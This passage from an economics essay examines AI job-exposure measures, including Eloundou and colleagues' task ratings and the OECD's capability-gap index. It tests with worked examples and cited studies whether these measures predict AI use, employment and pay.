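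exposure = Σ wⱼAⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where Aⱼ is how closely ability j relates to AI and wⱼ is how much the job relies on it. Nobody rates whether AI performs the ability well enough for the job.

In early 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues switched to rating single tasks. People and GPT-4 separately judged whether a language model could halve the time a task takes at the same quality. A task is E1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, E2 if it would need extra software, E3 if it would need image capabilities and E0 if the model would not help enough. The preferred score for a job adds the share of its tasks rated E1 to half the share rated E2. If two of a job's ten tasks are E1, four are E2 and four are E0, the score is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The score would be 0.6 if the extra software already existed everywhere, so the half weight builds a guess about adoption into a measure of capability.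 In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 66% of 2,087 work activities, and that small changes to the prompt altered its ratings.

Of the four measures, only the OECD's, from May 2026, directly uses an expert panel's ratings of AI. It compares AI's level on each of the nine capability scales with the level a job requires. According to Sanz (2026), in *Competencias básicas de los adultos e inteligencia artificial*, analysts from five OECD directorates rated the requirements of 40 occupations. Language models, which the OECD checked against the analysts' ratings, then rated the rest of the roughly 900 occupations, about 95% of the total.

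### A teacher's task in the OECD calculation

The OECD subtracts AI's level from the required level on each scale and weights the gap by how important the ability is to the job. The published scores imply that it then adds up the gaps. Chief executives score 11.71, and no average of gaps on a five-level scale could exceed 4. Several clerical jobs score exactly 0, so a surplus on one scale evidently does not cancel a shortfall on another. The index is then

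gap index = Σ wᵢ × max(0, Rᵢ − Aᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the level the job requires on scale i, Aᵢ is AI's level and wᵢ is the weight. A lower score means more exposure.

In 2025 the OECD tentatively rated the requirements of one teaching task, adapting lessons and materials to pupils' needs. The table combines those requirements with the November 2024 ratings of AI and with invented weights.

| Scale | Required | AI | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
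|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

If AI meets the task's demands on the other six scales, the total is 6.1. The OECD's average for education jobs is 5.8, but the closeness means little because this example uses invented weights and a single demanding task. If the OECD had rated AI's language at 2, as it nearly did, the total would be 7.0. A clerical job that requires only level 2 in language would have the same score under either rating.

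A sum of gaps doesn't show what kind of gap remains. Sanz reports an OECD scenario in which AI gains one level in its cognitive abilities. Legal jobs would then score 2.7 and construction and repair jobs 2.6, but almost all of the remaining gap would be cognitive for legal jobs and physical for construction and repair jobs. Better language models could close the cognitive gap but would do almost nothing to close the physical one.

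### How far the measures agree

Measures built in similar ways agree fairly well. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scored 19,265 O\*NET tasks by whether a leading language model with ordinary tools could do them to a professional standard. Among cognitive occupations, the share of tasks AI could do correlated at 0.80 with the 2023 scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

Henseke and colleagues gave nine language models the same instructions and asked them to rate 44 kinds of task in 25 groups of British occupations. Correlations between the models' rankings ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another. Raising the required time saving from a quarter to a half barely changed the ranking (the correlation was about 0.9) but cut the share of jobs above 0.5 from 29% to 4%. The models' rankings of which jobs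 are more exposed were therefore similar, but the number of "highly exposed" jobs depended mostly on the choice of model and the required time saving.

Measures built in different ways can differ even in how they rank jobs by exposure. In the British ratings, managers, professionals and technicians sit on average at the 69th percentile of exposure, and the lowest-skilled group at the 14th. Process plant labourers rank 77th of 78 occupations. On the OECD measure, where a smaller gap means more exposure, production jobs are second only to office work, with a gap of 1.8, and management is among the least exposed groups, at 5.5. Sanz calculates that across 22 occupational groups the OECD's gap correlates at 0.87 with the average cognitive and social demands of the work, so less demanding jobs are more exposed on this measure.

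The same conflict appears in Spain. An earlier study used the measure of Felten and colleagues and found managers, professionals and technicians among the most exposed groups. Under the OECD measure, these three groups, which make up 8.1 million of Spain's 22.4 million workers, are the furthest from AI's abilities. Sanz calls this a difference in coverage, not a contradiction, which is right as a matter of definition. A lawyer's work, for example, is exposed under the Felten measure because it depends heavily on language, but it requires language at a level the OECD thinks AI has not reached. A government deciding whom to retrain would still reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure it used.

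The ranking of jobs by exposure has also reversed over time. The International Labour Organization's brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) notes that early indices rated low-paid routine work as especially exposed, while newer ones give that rating to "brain work". *The atomic structure of work* (2026), which matched 618 of Frey and Osborne's occupations with newer scores, calls the change a "polar inversion". By the OECD's ratings, Frey and Osborne were right about social intelligence, which still has one of the largest average gaps (1.1 levels), and partly right about manipulation (0.7). They look wrong about creativity, which has the smallest gap (0.1), although the OECD cautions that the top of that scale describes exceptional creativity that few jobs need.

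### Whether exposure predicts the use of AI

Use is the fairest outcome to test because it is closest to what the ratings describe. Henseke and colleagues compared their index with what 5,784 British workers said in 2023 and 2024 about using AI at work. A randomly chosen user has a higher exposure score than a randomly chosen non-user about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Workers at the 75th percentile of exposure are about 19 percentage points more likely to report using AI than those at the 25th. This makes the index a useful predictor, given that it contains no information about a worker's employer or attitude to technology.

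It is not strictly a forecast, however, because the nine models date from 2024 to 2026. The later ones were probably trained on text about how people use AI, and may have rated tasks as exposed because workers were already using AI for them. Averaging the nine models' task ratings raises reliability from 0.75 to 0.96 but, as with human panels, can't remove an error they all share.

*Execution and Evaluation* finds a correlation of 0.60 between its capability score and observed use of Anthropic's Claude across all matched occupations. The correlation is 0.48 among cognitive occupations alone, so part of the first result reflects office workers using chatbots more than manual workers do. The second figure is more informative, and means that the score accounts for about 23% of the variation in use among cognitive occupations.

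Records of conversations also describe a platform's customers rather than the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise conversations, but only 3.4% of American employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations. A rating could correlate well with such data because it matches the occupations of Claude's customers.

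The jobs AI is rated most capable of doing are not always the ones it is used for most. In the OECD's index, billing clerks and data entry keyers have a gap of zero between what AI can do and what the job requires, while the gap for computing jobs would come close to zero (0.8) only if AI gained a cognitive level. Yet computing jobs dominate the conversations with Claude. The OECD's ratings from November 2024 are probably out of date for programming. But programmers can also get a great deal of use from AI that can't do their whole job, and an index of the gap to the whole job is badly suited to predicting that use.

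### Whether exposure predicts employment

*Artificial Intelligence and Employment* extended the exposure measure of Felten and colleagues to 23 OECD countries and found no clear relationship between exposure and employment growth in the years before chatbots. Among occupations with high computer use, though, the more exposed ones grew faster.

The best-known result since then is from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. They used payroll records and the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen, which is evidence against causes that would affect an entire occupation, such as falling demand for software.

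Other researchers dispute that AI caused the decline. Henseke and colleagues cite work by Lambert and Schindler (2026), who find that exposed jobs can also be done from home, and that remote work accounts for the fall in early-career hiring in their data. This could explain why only young workers were affected, if beginners are harder to train remotely. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in jobs that can't be done remotely, which conflicts with this result and leaves the question open. Henseke and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which suggests that rapid adoption of chatbots may not yet have detectably affected earnings or recorded hours.

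In the results below, one change to the analysis removed or greatly reduced the association.

| Outcome | First result | Change to the analysis | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK job adverts after 2022 (Henseke and colleagues) | Fewer in exposed jobs under all nine raters | Allow for remote work | More under seven raters, slightly fewer under two |
| US employment, scores weighted by Claude use (Yin and Ogut) | Clear association | Reweight to the workforce | 93% smaller, indistinguishable from zero |
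| US employment, scores weighted by Microsoft Copilot use (Yin and Ogut) | Clear association | Reweight to the workforce | 42% smaller, still significant |

Yin and Ogut used 13.1 million yearly records of individual Americans from 2015 to 2024. They kept the task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues fixed and changed only the source of the usage data that weighted them. With consumer data from Claude, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points in the earliest release and 0.22 points in the latest. With data from enterprise conversations, higher exposure was associated with higher employment at every release. The effects are small and unstable, so they are poor evidence for or against the task ratings.

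They also re-examined a result from Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), who found that the task ratings predicted the US government's employment projections when weighted by Claude use, but not on their own. Reweighting to the workforce cut that association from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points. Even the larger figure would be weak evidence of predictive validity, because the outcome is a forecast, and the government economists who made it might have read the same exposure studies and agreed with them.

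In data on 279,709 British employees, Henseke and colleagues found that the pay advantage of occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure over those at the 25th shrank by about 2% after 2022. It shrank whichever of the nine raters' scores were used. But the decline had started before the release of ChatGPT, so something other than chatbots must have started it.

### What a match or a mismatch shows

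AI's ability to do a task changes employment only if an employer adopts the system, it costs less than the worker, and the law allows it. The employer then has to decide whether to cut staff or produce more. *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (Nairametrics, 2026) reports on an OECD survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries. In most of the OECD and G20 countries, 60% to 75% of adults use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% use it daily for work.

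Even a good rating of job exposure should correlate weakly with employment. If exposure correlates at 0.5 with use, use correlates at 0.3 with job losses, and exposure affects jobs only through use, then exposure and job losses should correlate at 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A simple comparison across 89 independent occupation groups, the number in the British pay data, would detect a correlation that small less than a third of the time. If a study found a correlation of 0.4 instead, researchers would have reason to look for something else that exposed jobs share, such as remote work or overhiring during the pandemic.

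AI can also raise employment in some exposed jobs and lower it in others. In InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026), the economist Jeffrey Roach points out that diagnostic imaging centres are hiring because cheaper scans have raised demand, while demand for bookkeeping has fallen. If AI adds jobs in half of the exposed occupations and removes them in the other half, the overall correlation between exposure and employment could be zero even though every exposure rating is right.

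Publishers of exposure ratings mostly accept that the ratings have limits as predictors. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the OECD says its measure does not predict automation or job loss. The ILO says in its brief that exposure indicators "should not be used to forecast job losses". But InvestmentNews introduced the OECD's results as showing which workers face "the most immediate displacement risk".

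Failing to predict use counts more against a rating than failing to predict employment does. However, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) notes that workers may not use AI for a suitable task because of limited access, integration costs or low demand. If that is the reason, use should rise as access improves. If workers have had a good system for years and still don't use it for tasks that the raters called exposed, the raters were probably wrong.

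### What carries over to general indices

Raters largely agreed about which jobs were more exposed, but disagreed on whether almost none or over a third of jobs were highly exposed. The same problem applies to general indices. The claim that AI has covered 60% of the distance to general intelligence is about a level, which raters judge less reliably than rank. Experts are more likely to be right about a comparison, such as that AI is better at language than it was two years ago.

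Ranking jobs correctly does little to validate a panel's ratings of AI. The OECD compares every occupation with the same nine AI levels, so most of the difference in exposure between a file clerk and a judge comes from the ratings of their jobs. If the panel had overrated AI's cognitive abilities by a full level, file clerks would very likely still be among the most exposed, but the average gap would be badly wrong. Sanz finds that one extra cognitive level cuts the average gap for Spanish workers from 3.4 to 1.8.

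Tracking changes over time would test the panel's ratings. When the OECD next revises its AI levels, the gap between AI's abilities and a job's demands will close for some occupations and stay open for others. If the panel is right, AI use should then grow faster in the first group when jobs that are equally easy to do remotely are compared. In the OECD's scenario of a one-level cognitive advance, for example, AI should spread quickly through sales and computing and slowly through construction. The Singularity Index could not be tested this way, even with years of readings, because it publishes one number for all jobs.
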